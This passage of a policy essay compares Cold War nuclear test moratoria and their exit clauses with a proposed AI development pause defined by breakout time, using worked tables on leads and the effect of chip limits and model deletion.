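Readiness also made the treaty's exit clause more useful. The clause let a party withdraw with three months' notice, and the United States gave up its request to allow peaceful nuclear explosions in exchange for it. But preparing the Pacific series had taken almost six months from Kennedy's order, so the United States would not have been ready to test when the three months ended unless it had already done some of that work.

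The drawback of readiness is that a country prepared to answer a breakout is also prepared to start one. At Geneva in 1962, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin called Western preparations an ultimatum to accept the Western treaty or see atmospheric tests resume, according to the record of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC). The Western side denied it. In November 1961, Tsarapkin had told Dean, the American negotiator, that the "sole and only reason" for the Soviet tests was fear that the Americans were ahead. That was a convenient explanation after the tests, but if it was even partly true, visible American readiness could have strengthened the case in Moscow for testing.

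An example with invented numbers shows the dilemma. Suppose one state starts preparing to leave a moratorium, and its rival notices two months later and starts preparing at once. If the forbidden work then takes both states the same time, the first state's lead is two months plus the rival's preparation time, minus its own.

| Preparation time of the state that leaves (months) | Rival's preparation time (months) | Lead (months) | Time to talk before work begins (months) |
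|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | None (3 behind) | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | None |

A state that is ready to resume can gain seven months on an unready rival by leaving the halt, but an unready state gains nothing by leaving if its rival is ready. Neither can therefore safely let the other be the only one prepared. If both prepare, the one that leaves gets the same two-month lead as if neither had, and they lose the four months in which they could have talked.

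An AI halt would probably start in the bottom row. The United States dismantled most of its Pacific test site during the moratorium, but nobody would dismantle data centres that earn money from existing models, and companies would keep many of the engineers who run them. Neither side would need to pay for much extra readiness, and the length of the lead would depend mostly on how quickly each side could notice a forbidden training run and decide to respond.

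### A halt defined by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would lengthen the time anyone needs to reach a dangerous capability after breaking an AI pause. It borrows from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The pause's rules would first define the dangerous capability, either AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that can help someone carry out a biological attack. They would then set the permitted level low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting there would need two to three years to reach that capability.

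If a pause stopped AI development just below a dangerous level, the permitted models might be harmless themselves but leave a hidden project so close to that level that inspectors would find it too late. Current models already help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the progress toward that level may take less time than the fifth before it. The authority running the pause could lengthen the time needed to reach the dangerous level by limiting chips or ordering companies to delete their strongest models. If a better algorithm leaked, that time could shrink, and the authority might have to lower the level it permits.

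The target is hard to reach at the current pace. The proposal puts fully self-improving AI one to two years away, and the best openly available models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Deleting the closed models would therefore add at most six to eight months, since anyone can keep a copy of an open model:

| Time to danger from today's best models (months) | After deleting them (months) | Shortfall from two years | Shortfall from three years |
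|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18–20 | 4–6 months | 16–18 months |
| 24 | 30–32 | None | 4–6 months |

Limits on chips would have to make up the rest. In the top row, reaching three years would require them to make a hidden project take almost twice as long. This may be possible, since such a project would have far fewer chips and people than the whole industry has now. New supplies are also easier to control because one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But developers would still know what they learned from building a deleted model, so rebuilding it would take less time. The estimate of one to two years is also only one writer's judgment.

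The proposal sets a long target because its estimates could be badly wrong. A planned three years could turn out to be one, which is the proposal's minimum for giving governments time to react. With the same margin of error, a planned two years could turn out to be eight months, so only the three-year target meets that minimum.

Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and calculate roughly how long a bomb would take. No such measure exists for AI research, so governments would argue over every estimate, as well as over who had to give up what. Deleting the best closed models would remove most or all of the American lead over China, because that lead is about as large as the gap between closed and open models. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. An order to destroy its best model because of a leak elsewhere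 would severely test its willingness to comply.

The Iran deal also failed because of an unexpected party, the United States, which left in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The deal limited how fast Iran could break out, but it gave the other parties no comparable way to constrain the United States.

A two- or three-year project gives other governments time to stop it before it finishes, by persuasion, sanctions or force. The proposal allows for attacks on the data centres of particularly dangerous projects, but does not discuss who would order them or what would happen if the data centres belonged to a nuclear power. A long breakout time would not shorten the lead by itself, because a rival that restarts needs just as long.
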